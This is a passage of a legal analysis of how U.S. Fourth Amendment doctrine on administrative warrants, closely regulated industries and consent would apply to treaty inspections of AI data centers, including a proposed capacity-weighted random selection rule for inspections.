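The companies objected that firms at the top of the list would be inspected repeatedly while hundreds at the bottom would never be inspected. The Fifth Circuit replied that injury rates change from year to year and that an agency with limited staff may concentrate on the most dangerous workplaces. One company also complained that a state directory listed 93 Louisiana firms in its line of business, while OSHA's list included only 42. The court required OSHA to show that its criteria led to the company in question, not that it had treated every firm correctly. A judge could rely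 on a sworn description of the process unless the company produced facts suggesting that someone had manipulated the list.

Courts usually reached this result. The Justice Department's *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition* (1988), which urged the Supreme Court not to hear the steel companies' appeal, cited decisions from six other appeals courts approving similar warrant applications.

In *Brock v. Gretna Machine & Ironworks Inc* (1985), the Fifth Circuit held a warrant to inspect a Louisiana shipyard invalid because OSHA had not explained how it chose the shipyard. The court accepted the agency's plan for health inspections, which ranked industries by the toxic substances their workers might encounter. But OSHA had sworn that it selected the shipyard under the plan without saying how. The judges asked whether it had used a lottery or picked the shipyard deliberately and, if so, why. They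 noted that OSHA could have submitted its list of companies in code to keep the other targets secret. Local officials could add companies to the list, but a court would have to examine their reasons.

In *Trinity Industries, Inc. v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1994), the Sixth Circuit rejected part of an OSHA instruction that the Fifth Circuit had upheld for scheduled inspections. The instruction also let OSHA inspect an entire plant after an employee complaint if the company met three further conditions, including a high injury rate. In this case, an employee at a tank factory in Ohio had complained about badly wired tools, loose gas cylinders and oily floors. The Sixth Circuit held that the further conditions, however objective, could not make the selection neutral, because the process still began with a complaint. The court said OSHA should have obtained a warrant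 limited to the complaint, reviewed its findings and the injury records, and then applied for a second warrant if it wanted to see more.

The company still had to pay its fines of almost $33,000. The Sixth Circuit admitted the evidence because OSHA had relied on the warrant in good faith.

The dispute also shows how slowly these cases can move. The employee complained in February 1988, OSHA inspected the reported hazards that August, and it did not inspect the rest of the plant until after April 1989. The November 2025 draft AI agreement allows only 24 hours before a challenge inspection. Congress could shorten the process by requiring courts to hear objections within hours or by allowing most objections only after the visit, though by then a company's secrets may already be abroad.

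### Arms control and a plan for 120 data centers

The law professor Louis Henkin published a book on arms inspections and American law in 1958, before *Frank*, so he could not draw on any of these cases. Koplow returned to the subject in *Arms Control Inspection* (1988), after the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty eliminating a class of nuclear missiles. It is probably the first systematic treatment of such inspections under the modern rules. Koplow concluded that the United States could lawfully carry out many of the verification procedures under discussion, but that some would require some kind of warrant and others would be unconstitutional in any form. He therefore wanted American negotiators to use the Fourth Amendment as a guide in deciding what to propose.

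Negotiators of an AI treaty could start with a selection rule that an American judge would accept. Suppose the United States has 120 declared data centers and the treaty allows 24 routine inspections a year. If every site were equally likely to be selected, each would be inspected once every five years on average. But a site with 200,000 chips can break the treaty's limits on training much faster than one with 1,000, so the agency might weight the selection by computing capacity.

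Assume that the 120 sites together have the capacity of 12 million H100 chips and that no single site has more than 500,000. The Virginia data center, counting both halves, has about 214,000. Its chance of selection in a given year is

24 × 214,000 ÷ 12,000,000 = 0.428, or about 43 percent.

Over three years, the chance of at least one visit would be about 81 percent. A judge might see the following rule:

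> 1. Each January, the agency lists all declared data centers in order of registration number, with their capacity in H100 equivalents on December 31.
> 2. The agency numbers the units of capacity consecutively from the first site to the last and divides the total by 24 to get the interval.
> 3. A court clerk draws a random number between 1 and the interval. The agency selects the site that contains the unit with that number, and then the site that contains the unit at each further interval.
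> 4. No official may add, remove or replace a site. If a selected site has closed, the agency takes the next site on the list.
> 5. Inspectors may enter the rooms that contain the chips, count them and compare their serial numbers with the register. They may not read data stored on the machines.

With 12 million units, the interval is 500,000. Suppose the Virginia site has units 4,050,001 to 4,264,000 and the clerk draws 137,402. Adding the interval eight times gives 4,137,402, which is in the Virginia range, so the site is selected. An official could swear to these numbers and attach the list with the other owners' names replaced by codes, and the judge could check the selection in a minute. This would supply what the application in *Gretna* lacked.

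The owner might object that OSHA's safety plan relied on actual injuries, while a plan based on computing capacity would not. The health plan in *Gretna* is a closer comparison, because it relied on the harm that workplace substances could cause. The Fifth Circuit refused to second-guess the agency's view of which substances were dangerous. Another court might similarly accept a judgment by Congress that large concentrations of chips are dangerous, although the evidence for it would be more contested than the toxicology was.

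The rule might also tempt someone to use small sites for forbidden work, because a site with 1,000 chips would have only a 0.2 percent chance of selection each year. The agency could instead choose 20 sites by capacity and four more by an equal lottery among the remaining 100, much as OSHA reserved some inspections for low-hazard businesses. This would raise the small site's chance to about 4 percent and lower the Virginia site's to about 38 percent. The agency should not copy OSHA's exemption for recently inspected companies, because a data center that knew it would have no inspection for two years could schedule forbidden work for that period.

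### How an override spoils the plan

Now suppose the agency's director may replace up to four of the selected sites whenever this would "serve the purposes of the agreement". The clerk's draw does not select the Virginia site, but the director adds it. The official who applies for the warrant can no longer use the arithmetic to explain the choice. He can say only that the director wanted the site inspected. The director may have had a good reason, or she may have been punishing a company that had criticized her, and the judge could not tell which from the application.

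The override would not necessarily invalidate the inspections of the 20 remaining sites, but it could expose them to litigation. Under *Industrial Steel*, an official could swear that the neutral rule had led to each site. But if the owner of one showed that the director had removed four competitors from the draw for no stated reason, a court would have to look beyond that sworn statement.

The agency could keep some flexibility by defining the grounds in advance. For example, it could add any site whose electricity use differs by more than 20 percent from what its registered chips should need. This criterion is neutral if the agency applies it to every site. An employee's tip about one server hall should lead to a separate warrant application based on specific evidence. Following *Trinity*, the agency would first ask for access to that hall and seek another warrant if the evidence there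 justified a wider search.

### When an international body will not give its reasons

The case is harder when an international body picks the site. The body might tell the United States to admit inspectors to the Virginia data center next week without explaining why, perhaps to protect an informant or a member state's satellite data.

If the body had used a published lottery, the draw itself would be the reason for the selection, so secrecy about the body's reasons would not be an obstacle. An American official could describe the procedure and attach a certificate of the result. In *Industrial Steel*, the officials who signed the affidavits could rely on colleagues for steps they had not carried out themselves. No court appears to have decided whether an official can rely on a foreign organization in the same way. A judge would be more likely to accept such reliance if American observers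 had watched the draw.

If the body chose the site deliberately, merely saying so would probably not satisfy the judge, who would face the question that OSHA left unanswered in *Gretna*. The American official could not answer it either. The body could instead give its reasons to the judge alone. American judges already review classified evidence in private when the government asks to wiretap suspected foreign agents. But a rival government might not trust an American court with its intelligence, and a short summary might not contain enough specific evidence for a warrant.

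The government could argue that Congress had made the body's choice itself a "reasonable legislative standard." The argument would be strongest for declared sites, if the treaty capped the number of visits and confined inspectors to counting chips. An international body also has less reason than a local official to harass a particular American company. But some of its members may have companies that compete with the lab in Virginia, and a cap on visits wouldn't stop the body from choosing the same lab every time. *Barlow's* was mainly about officials' power to choose whom to search, so a court would probably want some protection against that kind of targeting. Congress has specified what officials must swear to before a judge authorizes a chemical or nuclear inspection, but it has not done so for AI.

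A judge's refusal to issue a warrant could also put the United States in breach of a treaty. Jerry Stockton and two co-authors addressed this problem in *Harmonizing the Chemical Weapons Convention with the United States Constitution* (1992), written for the Defense Nuclear Agency while the chemical treaty was still a draft. Because of this risk, they advised against requiring warrants for challenge inspections of declared sites and looked for a way to allow those inspections without one. For undeclared sites, they recommended warrants based on the administrative standard. Under the American negotiating position at the time, a country could refuse an inspection of an undeclared site if it conflicted with the country's own legal obligations, so a judge could deny a warrant without causing a breach. The November 2025 AI draft has no such exception. If its drafters want the treaty body to keep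 its reasons secret, they would need to add one or accept the risk of an American breach.

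## Warrantless inspection of closely regulated industries

If inspectors did not need a warrant, there would be no risk of a judge refusing to issue one. Officials can inspect some businesses without a warrant under an exception for closely regulated industries. The Supreme Court has applied the exception to liquor dealers, gun dealers, mines and automobile junkyards, but in *Barlow's* it declined to apply it to every workplace in the country.

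A court allows an inspection under this exception only if the industry is closely regulated, so that anyone who enters it should expect inspectors, and the inspection program meets three conditions from the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger* (1987). In *Johnson v. Smith*, a federal appeals case about Kansas dog kennels, Judge Hartz (2024) reviewed the decisions since 1970 and noted that the ones before *Burger* did not spell out this test.

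### Liquor and firearms

*Colonnade Catering Corp. v. United States* (1970) began when a federal tax agent, a guest at a party at a New York catering business, noticed a possible violation of the liquor tax laws. Agents later returned and asked the company's president to open a locked storeroom. He asked whether they had a warrant, and they said they did not need one. When he still refused to open it, an agent broke the lock and took bottles that the agents suspected had been illegally refilled.

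The Court agreed that Congress could authorize warrantless inspections of liquor dealers, because English and colonial laws had allowed them and Congress had given federal officers a similar power over distillers and importers in 1791, the year the states ratified the Fourth Amendment. But the caterer won because Congress had made refusing entry an offense punishable by a fine and had not authorized agents to break in. A statute can therefore authorize warrantless inspections without authorizing forced entry.

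*United States v. Biswell* (1972) extended the exception to gun sales, which the federal government had regulated for a much shorter time. A policeman and a Treasury agent visited a pawnshop operator who had a federal license to sell sporting weapons. When the operator asked about a warrant, the agent answered that the law authorized the inspection. The operator unlocked his gun storeroom, and the agent found two sawed-off rifles that the operator was not licensed to possess.

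Justice White, who had written *Camara* and *See*, upheld the search. He considered firearms inspections essential to preventing violent crime and thought they would fail if dealers were warned. A dealer can move a gun in minutes, whereas building code violations are hard to hide or fix quickly. White also reasoned that a dealer who accepts a federal license knows that inspectors will come and receives a copy of the rules every year. It did not matter whether the dealer had really consented, because the inspection's legality depended on the statute.

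### Mines and the remark about nuclear power

In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a federal inspector wanted to see whether a company had corrected safety violations found on an earlier visit to its Wisconsin stone quarries. The company's president, Douglas Dewey, demanded a warrant. The Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977 gave inspectors a right of entry and forbade advance notice of inspections.

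The Court upheld the inspections, mainly because the Act did much of what a warrant would have done. It required at least four inspections a year of every underground mine and two of every surface mine, and follow-up visits to check on earlier violations. The safety standards were in the Act or in published regulations. A mine operator therefore knew how often to expect inspectors and what they would look for, whereas the statute in *Barlow's* had let OSHA officials decide whom to inspect and when. The Act also prohibited forced entry. If an operator refused entry, the government had to ask a court for an injunction, and the operator could raise any special privacy concerns there.

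Dewey argued that quarries had no long tradition of regulation, since federal law had covered them only since 1966. Justice Marshall, for the majority, answered that the pervasiveness and regularity of regulation mattered most. He wrote that its duration would often be important, but that using duration as the only criterion would produce absurd results, because officials could never inspect "new or emerging industries, including ones such as the nuclear power industry" without a warrant, even if the danger was great and the inspection program was carefully designed.

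That remark is useful to any government that wants to inspect a new technology, but the Court made it as an illustration in a case about quarries, and nuclear plants already operated under detailed federal licenses. Marshall's reasoning therefore supports warrantless inspection of a recently regulated industry more clearly than of a lightly regulated one.

Justice Stewart, the only dissenter, objected that the Court had let the amendment's protection shrink as government grew. He argued that the ruling let Congress escape the warrant requirement by calling an industry dangerous and regulating it heavily, and that owners most need protection when they are heavily regulated.

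### Burger's junkyard

Joseph Burger dismantled cars and sold the parts from an open lot in Brooklyn. Around noon on November 17, 1982, five plainclothes officers from the police department's Auto Crimes Division arrived and asked for his license and his "police book," a record of the vehicles and parts he had acquired. He had neither. The officers said they would inspect the yard under a state statute, and he did not object. They copied identification numbers from several vehicles and parts, checked the numbers against a police computer, and found that some of the items were stolen.

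New York's highest court held the statute unconstitutional because, in its view, it served only to help the police find evidence of crime. The Supreme Court reversed 6–3. Justice Blackmun first found that vehicle dismantling was a closely regulated industry. Operators needed a license, had to keep the police book and show it on demand, and had to display their registration number on their premises and on the parts they handled. They faced criminal penalties for violations. By Hartz's count, Blackmun cited similar laws in 38 other states.

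New York had passed its licensing law only in 1973 and added the inspection power in 1979. Blackmun thought this mattered little because automobile junkyards were also fairly new. He treated them as a branch of the general junk trade, which officials in New York City and Brooklyn had been able to inspect without warrants for at least 140 years.

Blackmun then turned to the inspection program and applied three conditions, drawn from the earlier cases:

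1. The government must have a substantial interest behind the regulatory scheme. Owners had reported more than 130,000 cars stolen in New York in 1976, with losses above $225 million. Blackmun also pointed to evidence that junkyards were the main market for stolen vehicles and parts, so regulating them could reduce theft.
2. Warrantless inspections must be necessary to further the scheme. Stolen parts pass through a junkyard quickly, and Blackmun concluded that only frequent, unannounced visits would catch them.
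3. The statute must provide an adequate substitute for a warrant. It has to tell owners that the law authorizes the search and what its scope is, and it has to limit the inspectors' discretion. New York's statute allowed inspections during business hours and confined them to the records and to the vehicles and parts that operators had to record.

The Court also rejected the state court's objection about evidence of crime. Blackmun wrote that a state may address the same problem through both regulation and criminal law, and that an inspection is not unlawful just because the inspector is a police officer or discovers a crime. This gives the government more latitude than *Michigan v. Tyler* gave arson investigators, but the inspection must still be part of a genuine regulatory scheme.

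### Brennan's dissent

Justice Brennan thought that New York failed on both questions. Justice Marshall joined his whole dissent, and Justice O'Connor joined all but one part.

Brennan did not consider the industry closely regulated. Dismantlers had to register, pay a fee, keep records and display their registration number, but New York did not regulate the condition of their yards, their equipment or their methods. Mine operators, by contrast, had to follow detailed rules about how they worked. Brennan wrote that if New York's few requirements were enough, few businesses would fall outside the exception, and that the Court had in effect overruled *See*.

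He also saw no adequate substitute for a warrant in New York's statute. The mine safety law required a minimum number of inspections, but New York's statute set no minimum or maximum and had no rules for how police should choose which junkyards to inspect.

The majority's own account supports Brennan on this last point. Blackmun noted that the record did not show why officers had chosen Burger's yard that day, though they apparently worked from a list compiled by detectives. In *Gretna*, two years earlier, a warrant to inspect a shipyard had failed because OSHA could not explain its choice of that yard. An owner inspected under the exception may therefore get less explanation than one inspected under a warrant.

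In the part of his dissent that O'Connor did not join, Brennan argued that the officers had conducted a criminal search. Burger had admitted that he had no license or police book, so they knew he had broken the regulatory rules. With no book to compare with the cars, they could use the identification numbers only to learn whether he possessed stolen property.

In *People v. Scott* (1992), New York's highest court held that the state constitution does not allow the warrant exception for closely regulated industries that *New York v. Burger* (Blackmun, 1987) had approved under the Fourth Amendment. The decision limits state and city officials but would not bind federal inspectors acting under a federal statute.

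### How *Patel* narrowed the exception

Lower courts had extended the exception to many kinds of business before *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) made further extensions harder. A group of motel operators sued over a city ordinance that required hotels to record information about their guests and show the register to any police officer on demand. The Court held, five to four, that the city had to give operators precompliance review before punishing them for refusing, unless hotels were closely regulated.

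Justice Sotomayor, writing for the majority, concluded that hotels were not closely regulated. She wrote that the Court had found only four industries that qualified in 45 years: selling liquor, dealing in firearms, mining and running an automobile junkyard. Each posed "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare", and nothing inherent in running a hotel did. Los Angeles hotels needed a license and had to collect taxes, post their rates and meet sanitary standards, but so did many other businesses. If such rules were enough, almost any business would qualify. Old laws requiring innkeepers to accept paying guests did not help the city's case, because they had not subjected inns to warrantless searches.

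According to Hartz, the Court also declined to count the challenged inspection rule itself as evidence that hotels were closely regulated. Otherwise a government could qualify for the exception just by passing the inspection law that the exception was meant to justify. An appeals court expressed the same doubt in *Free Speech Coalition v. Attorney General* (2016), which concerned a federal requirement that producers of sexually explicit material keep age records. A statute implementing an inspection treaty would face the same difficulty if it did little more than authorize inspections.

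The Court found that the ordinance would have failed in any case because it did not meet two of *Burger*'s conditions. The police could get an ex parte warrant if they needed surprise, or guard a register until a judge heard the operator's objections. The ordinance also did not limit which hotels officers could inspect or how often.

Justice Scalia, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Thomas, replied that the exception depended on what people expect when they enter a trade, and never on danger. He pointed out that junkyards and caterers that serve alcohol are not especially dangerous, and that lower courts had applied the exception to pharmacies, nursing homes, barbershops and rabbit dealers. He added that officials in the founding era had commonly searched inns without warrants, and that criminals use motels for prostitution and human trafficking. The majority answered that criminals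 can use almost any business, and that this does not make the business itself dangerous.

Scalia also thought the ordinance met *Burger*'s conditions. It let police inspect only a guest register, while the police in *Burger* could walk through a yard and examine its stock. He found it odd to fault Los Angeles for not limiting the number of inspections, since the schemes in *Dewey* and *Burger* had no maximum either.

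His account fits the earlier opinions better in one respect, because *Biswell* and *Dewey* both emphasize what owners know when they enter the business. It is also hard to see an automobile junkyard as inherently dangerous in the way a mine is. Sotomayor's account keeps the exception narrower, because if owners' expectations were enough, any long-standing inspection law could create the expectations that justify it.

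### Disagreement in the lower courts

The Supreme Court did not say in *Patel* whether an industry must be dangerous to qualify as closely regulated or whether danger is only one factor. Hartz found that the Fifth, Sixth and Seventh Circuits treat danger as a factor, while the Eighth Circuit seems to require it. He also quoted a leading treatise in which the law professor Wayne LaFave describes *Patel*'s attention to danger as a departure from earlier assumptions.

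The Eighth Circuit's approach may not be much harder for the government to satisfy. In *Calzone v. Olson* (2019), a Missouri rancher argued that the state could not stop and inspect his dump truck without a warrant because he used it only for his ranch and was exempt from most trucking rules. The court still placed him in the closely regulated trucking industry because he had to follow rules on weight, size and safety, and because a heavy truck could injure other drivers or damage the road whether or not he hauled for hire.

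Much can depend on how broadly a court defines the industry. Courts did not distinguish the quarry in *Dewey* from mining in general, or the rancher's truck from other trucks. But in *Mexican Gulf Fishing Co. v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2023), a challenge to a rule that required tracking devices on charter boats, the Fifth Circuit refused to treat the boats as part of the fishing industry. Charter boats accounted for a tiny share of the catch, and federal law already distinguished them from commercial fishing. The risk of overfishing by the whole industry therefore did not make charter boats closely regulated.

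Courts also ask for evidence that officials need to enter without a warrant. In *Free Speech Coalition*, FBI agents testified that a producer probably could not assemble missing records on short notice. They had given advance notice of about a third of their inspections and reported no fabrication. In *Liberty Coins v. Goodman* (2018), Ohio's chief examiner said that only one precious-metal dealer in three years had refused to show his records. Both courts concluded that the warrantless inspections were unnecessary.

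### The dog trainers in Kansas

Scott Johnson trains hunting dogs on the Kansas homestead where he lives with his wife, Harlene Hoyt. Kansas required him to have a kennel license and held that by accepting it, he consented to inspections. Since 2018, state law had forbidden inspectors to announce routine visits in advance. If nobody let them in within 30 minutes, the state charged $200, and it could suspend or revoke the license of an owner who refused an inspection.

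A federal judge dismissed the couple's lawsuit, but the Tenth Circuit revived their Fourth Amendment claims in June 2024. To decide whether an industry is closely regulated, Hartz wrote, a court should consider:

- the history of warrantless inspections in the industry
- how extensive and intrusive the regulations are
- whether other jurisdictions regulate the industry in a similar way
- whether the industry would threaten the public welfare without regulation

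Kansas wanted the court to consider all animal businesses together. Hartz considered only kennels that board or train other people's dogs, because those dogs' owners have their own reasons to make sure the kennel treats the dogs well. Kansas had inspected such kennels without warrants for 33 years, which he considered short compared with the history of regulating liquor or junk dealing. The state's detailed rules on housing, feeding and veterinary care supported its case, but he thought detailed rules were not enough unless kennel owners could also learn from them to expect unannounced inspections. By his count, only nine states allowed such inspections of boarding or training kennels, compared with the 38 state laws in *Burger*.

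Hartz read *Patel*'s emphasis on danger as potentially helping the government too. Citing *Dewey*'s nuclear example, he reasoned that a court could treat a new industry with no history of inspections as closely regulated if it presents a substantial new threat. He did not need this point to reach his decision, since dog training is neither new nor especially dangerous, but it is one of the clearest recent statements that danger can make up for a missing history.

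The couple also argued that the exception concerns only expectations of privacy, so it could not justify a physical intrusion like the one in *Jones*. Hartz replied that earlier courts had never denied that these inspections were searches, but had found them reasonable. He added that nothing in *Patel*, decided after *Jones*, suggested that the rules for regulatory inspections had changed. An owner therefore cannot defeat the exception simply by showing that an inspector physically entered the property.

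Hartz assumed that the Kansas program met *Burger*'s requirement of an adequate substitute for a warrant. Regulations scheduled the next inspection in 15 to 24 months for a kennel that had passed its last three, and in 3 to 12 months for one that had failed either of its last two. Inspectors could choose only the date, and they had to come on weekdays between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m.

He was less convinced that the state needed warrantless entry. A kennel can't enlarge its cages or fix a badly built shed while an inspector goes to court. Inspectors would miss other violations even on a surprise visit. For example, a dog may not be tethered for more than two hours at a time, but an inspector who sees a tethered dog doesn't know how long it has been there. The state would need evidence from practice that ordinary inspections backed by ex parte warrants did not work.

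The case went back to the trial court, where Judge Kathryn Vratil ruled for the couple on June 11, 2025. animallaw.info's *Johnson v. Smith* (2025) reproduces her opinion. Kansas had conceded that running such a kennel is not inherently dangerous, and when the legislature first considered regulating boarding kennels, neither the state attorney general's office nor the livestock commissioner saw a need for it. Vratil held that the industry was not closely regulated. She also held that the state had shown neither a substantial interest nor a need for warrantless entry, although the inspection schedule was an adequate substitute for a warrant.

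Her reasoning about necessity depended partly on timing. Kansas already gave owners 30 minutes to open the door, and officials could obtain a search warrant in 15 minutes or less. They had been able to seek administrative warrants since 2012 and had never done so. The state replied that no kennel had refused a routine inspection since 2018, and argued that this proved the program worked. But refusal was a crime and could cost an owner his license, so the record does not show how many owners would have refused if they had been free to.

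Vratil permanently barred Kansas from making surprise routine inspections of boarding and training kennels without a warrant, and from requiring owners to agree to them when renewing a license. The state can still inspect a kennel before first licensing it, after a complaint, or with an administrative warrant. Her ruling binds only the parties, and its finding about danger has little bearing on an industry that actually is dangerous. Under her reasoning, though, the government would still need evidence that warrantless inspections of such an industry are necessary.

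### New York's car services

A dispute now before the Second Circuit may show how far *Patel* has narrowed the exception. Since 2017, New York City has required car services to report the time, driver and location of their trips. Wheely, a chauffeur company, challenged the rule in court, and Judge Colleen McMahon ruled for the city in April 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *NYC Defeats Privacy Challenge to Ride-Share Trip-Reporting Rules*, 2026). The city's Taxi and Limousine Commission says it needs the records to prevent driver fatigue and protect passengers (Spear's, *Privacy an asymmetrical risk for the rich*).

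McMahon found the car-service industry closely regulated. She pointed to rules on ownership, background checks, vehicle inspections and contracts with drivers, and wrote that the city left "virtually no aspect" of the business unregulated. She also found that the industry posed risks that justified close oversight. As a separate ground, she held that companies could get precompliance review by challenging the rules in state court.

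Wheely (2026) argues on appeal that driving passengers for hire is not "intrinsically dangerous" and that many of the city's rules apply to all businesses. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports the company. Its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that a decade of trip reporting is not a long history and that the number of regulations has never been enough by itself. It also rejects the idea that the rules gained constitutional support because established companies had not challenged them.

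Some of these arguments go further than the cases do. *Burger* upheld an inspection power that was only three years old when the police used it, though Blackmun could point to the much older regulation of junk dealers. The Chamber's point about general business rules has more support, since such rules did not help the government in *Barlow's* or *Patel*. But McMahon also relied on rules specific to car services, and the Second Circuit will have to decide whether those are enough. The appeal was still pending in the summer of 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Wheely USA, Inc. v. New York* (2026). If the court affirms on McMahon's reasoning about the industry, detailed regulation and fairly ordinary risks could be enough for the exception to apply. If it accepts Wheely's argument about danger, even a thoroughly regulated business could insist on a warrant or precompliance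 review unless the work itself threatened the public.

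## Consent by owners, tenants and government contractors

Inspectors need neither a warrant nor the exception for closely regulated industries if someone with authority over the premises agrees to let them in. Justice White expected in *Barlow's* that most businesses would consent to inspection, and many data center operators might. But several companies may share control of one data center, and some of them depend on the government for contracts, permits or land. A court may therefore have to decide whether the right company consented and whether it did so freely.

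### What counts as consent

In the leading case, *Schneckloth v. Bustamonte* (1973), a California policeman stopped a car with a burned-out headlight and six men inside at 2:40 a.m. He asked Joe Alcala, a passenger whose brother owned the car, whether he could search it. Alcala said "Sure, go ahead" and opened the trunk. The police found three stolen checks under the back seat, and a court convicted another passenger, Robert Bustamonte.

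A federal appeals court ruled for Bustamonte because nobody had established that Alcala knew he could refuse. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, holding that judges should decide from all the circumstances whether consent was voluntary. The government must prove that the person agreed freely, without force or threats, including implied ones. It does not have to prove that the person knew he could refuse, though that knowledge is one factor.

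A company with lawyers can seldom claim that it didn't understand its rights, but it has a better argument that its consent was invalid if officials told it that it had no choice. In *Bumper v. North Carolina* (1968), officers told a woman that they had a warrant to search her house, and she let them in. The prosecution later relied on her consent instead of the warrant. The Court held that the consent was invalid, because an officer who claims to have a warrant is in effect telling the occupant that she has no right to resist.

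The Virginia owner would be in a similar position if a federal official told it that the treaty required it to open the building. If no valid law supported that claim, the owner's agreement would not count as consent. If a valid statute authorized warrantless entry, as the firearms law did in *Biswell*, the inspection would be lawful whether or not the owner agreed. Officials can usually say they will apply for a warrant if the owner refuses, provided they mean it and have grounds for one.

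Consent also covers only what a reasonable person would have understood from the exchange, under *Florida v. Jimeno* (1991). An owner who agrees to a chip count has not agreed to let anyone copy training code. Lower courts generally allow people to withdraw consent during a search if they do so clearly. The inspector must then stop unless he has some other authority to continue, but he keeps the knowledge of what he has already seen.

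### Who can open which doors in Virginia

The owner can admit inspectors to the parts of the site it controls, such as the loading docks, the cooling plant and the half of the building that holds its own cloud machines, but usually not to the half it leases to the AI lab. In *Chapman v. United States* (1961), a Georgia landlord smelled whiskey mash at a house he had rented out, and police entered through a window with his approval. The Court held that he could not consent for his tenant, even though he might have had a right to enter and check for damage.

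*Stoner v. California* (1964) applied the same principle to a hotel clerk who opened a guest's room for the police. Hotel guests expect maids and repairmen to come in, but this does not allow the clerk to admit anyone he likes. Similarly, the lab's lease probably lets the owner's technicians into its server hall to repair a cooling pipe, but the owner could not use that right to bring in treaty inspectors. The lab itself would have to consent.

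In *United States v. Matlock* (1974), the Court held that a person who shares access to or control of a place for most purposes can consent to a search of it, because the others who share it have accepted that risk. A control room where the owner's and the lab's engineers both work every day would probably qualify. Under *Illinois v. Rodriguez* (1990), a search is also valid if officials reasonably but wrongly believe that the person consenting has authority. Inspectors who arrive with a register showing which company holds which chips could seldom claim such a mistake.

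The facility's owner and the lab might disagree about whether to let inspectors in. In *Georgia v. Randolph* (2006), a wife consented to a police search of the family home, but her husband was present and refused. The Court held that his refusal prevailed over her consent. It relied on customs among people who share a home, so a lower court might not extend the ruling to a data center's control room. An official facing such a disagreement would do better to get a warrant.

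Cloud customers usually own no equipment in the building, so the owner can let inspectors count the chips without asking thousands of customers. But some companies put their own servers in locked cages in someone else's data center, an arrangement called colocation. Such a customer would be more like the tenant in *Chapman*, and the owner could not let inspectors into the cage without the customer's consent.

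A person who can consent to a search of a computer cannot always consent to a search of every file on it. In *Trulock v. Freeh* (2001), two housemates shared a computer and protected their files with separate passwords. The Fourth Circuit, whose decisions bind federal trial courts in Virginia, held that one housemate could not consent to a search of the other's protected files, which it compared to a locked footlocker in a shared room. A cloud customer with encrypted data on a provider's server could make the same argument, although its contract with the provider might weaken that argument.

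At the California offices, the lab could consent to an inspection of its own rooms and computers, even if an employee objected. In *United States v. Ziegler* (2007), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held that an employer could consent to a search of an employee's work computer because the company owned and monitored it. The employer's consent would not normally extend to the employee's own phone or bag.

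The *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* leaves some doubt about whose consent officials need at divided sites. Before an inspection, officials must notify both the owner and the operator, occupant or agent in charge, but they need to seek consent from only one of them, any of whom may refuse for any reason. If Congress copied this wording for AI, officials might think the owner's consent was enough for the whole building. *Chapman* would still protect the lab, so a statute for data centers should require consent from each company for the part it controls.

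### Consent written into a contract

A company can also agree to inspections in advance. *Zap v. United States* (1946) concerned an engineer whose Navy contract for experimental work on airplane wings let the government inspect his accounts and records. Federal agents audited them and found evidence that he had overcharged for a test pilot. The Court held that, by accepting this term to get the government's business, he had given up any privacy in the records related to the contract. The Court vacated the judgment a year later on other grounds, but it has continued to cite the opinion on consent, including in *Schneckloth*.

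Zap's agreement was narrow. The government was paying for the work and needed the records of it to check the bill. His staff also cooperated with the audit, so the Court did not have to decide what the agents could have done if he had withdrawn his consent. A contractor that breaks such an agreement may lose the contract or owe damages, but it is less clear that officials could enter over its objection without a warrant.

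The decision matters to AI companies because several sell to the government. In 2025, the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Under *Zap*, the department could probably insist on auditing the work it buys. A clause that opened all of a lab's training runs to Chinese inspectors would go much further, because most of those runs would have nothing to do with the contract.

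### Soviet inspectors in Utah

The closest historical example of a private company accepting foreign treaty inspectors is Hercules, under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. The treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, and it let each country monitor the gates of one missile plant in the other for up to 13 years. American inspectors went to Votkinsk, in Russia, and Soviet inspectors went to Magna, Utah, where Hercules had made rocket motors for the Pershing II missile.

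Up to 30 Soviet inspectors could be stationed at the site at a time. They watched the exits and could check vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, but could not walk through the production buildings. This was a less intrusive form of what the November 2025 AI draft calls continuous monitoring. Inspectors at the gates of the Virginia data center could see chips leave but could not tell what the chips inside were computing.

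Hercules owned the plant, so under the reasoning in *Reid* the treaty alone could not override its Fourth Amendment rights. The access appears to have been based on the company's consent, given through arrangements with the Defense Department, rather than on a warrant. No court seems to have ruled on whether that consent was valid or what would have happened if Hercules had withdrawn it.

Hercules was also an unusually easy case because it made missile motors for the government and had strong business reasons to cooperate. An AI lab that earns most of its money from private customers has less reason to agree, and Hercules's consent would not be a precedent for compelling the lab to accept inspection. The government might then want to use contracts or permits to persuade it.

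### What the government may demand in return

The *unconstitutional conditions* doctrine limits that kind of bargaining. In *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972), a Texas college declined to renew the contract of a teacher who had criticized its governing board. The Supreme Court explained that the government may not deny someone a benefit for exercising a constitutional right, even if they have no right to the benefit. Otherwise officials could use money or permits to get what they can't lawfully order. But the government attaches conditions to almost everything it gives, and the Court has never settled on one test for conditions that involve searches.

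The government's best precedent is *Wyman v. James* (1971). New York ended a mother's welfare payments because she would not let a caseworker visit her home, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision 6–3. The Court reasoned that the visit was not a search, because she could refuse it and lose only the payments. It also held that the visit would be reasonable even if it were a search, because the state gave notice and wanted to know whether the money was helping her child.

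A federal appeals court read the government's power more narrowly in *Lebron v. Secretary of the Florida Department of Children and Families* (2014). Florida required all applicants for one type of cash assistance to consent to a drug test. The court held that consent given to get the money did not make the tests constitutional. Florida still had to show that it was reasonable to test applicants without suspecting them of drug use, and it had not.

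Cases about land use offer a more specific test. In *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994), a city would let a woman expand her hardware store only if she gave up part of her land for drainage and a bicycle path. The Court held that the demand had to be related to the expansion's effects and roughly proportional to them. In *Cedar Point*, the Court applied similar reasoning to conditions that give officials access to property. These cases are about taking property, so passing their test would not by itself make a search reasonable, but they suggest how a judge might assess an AI inspection clause.

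A permit to run a very large cluster could probably require the operator to accept chip counts, because the counts concern the activity the permit allows. The government would have more trouble demanding training code in return for an ordinary building permit. Judge Vratil's order in the Kansas kennel case also suggests that making consent a condition of every license renewal is legally risky.

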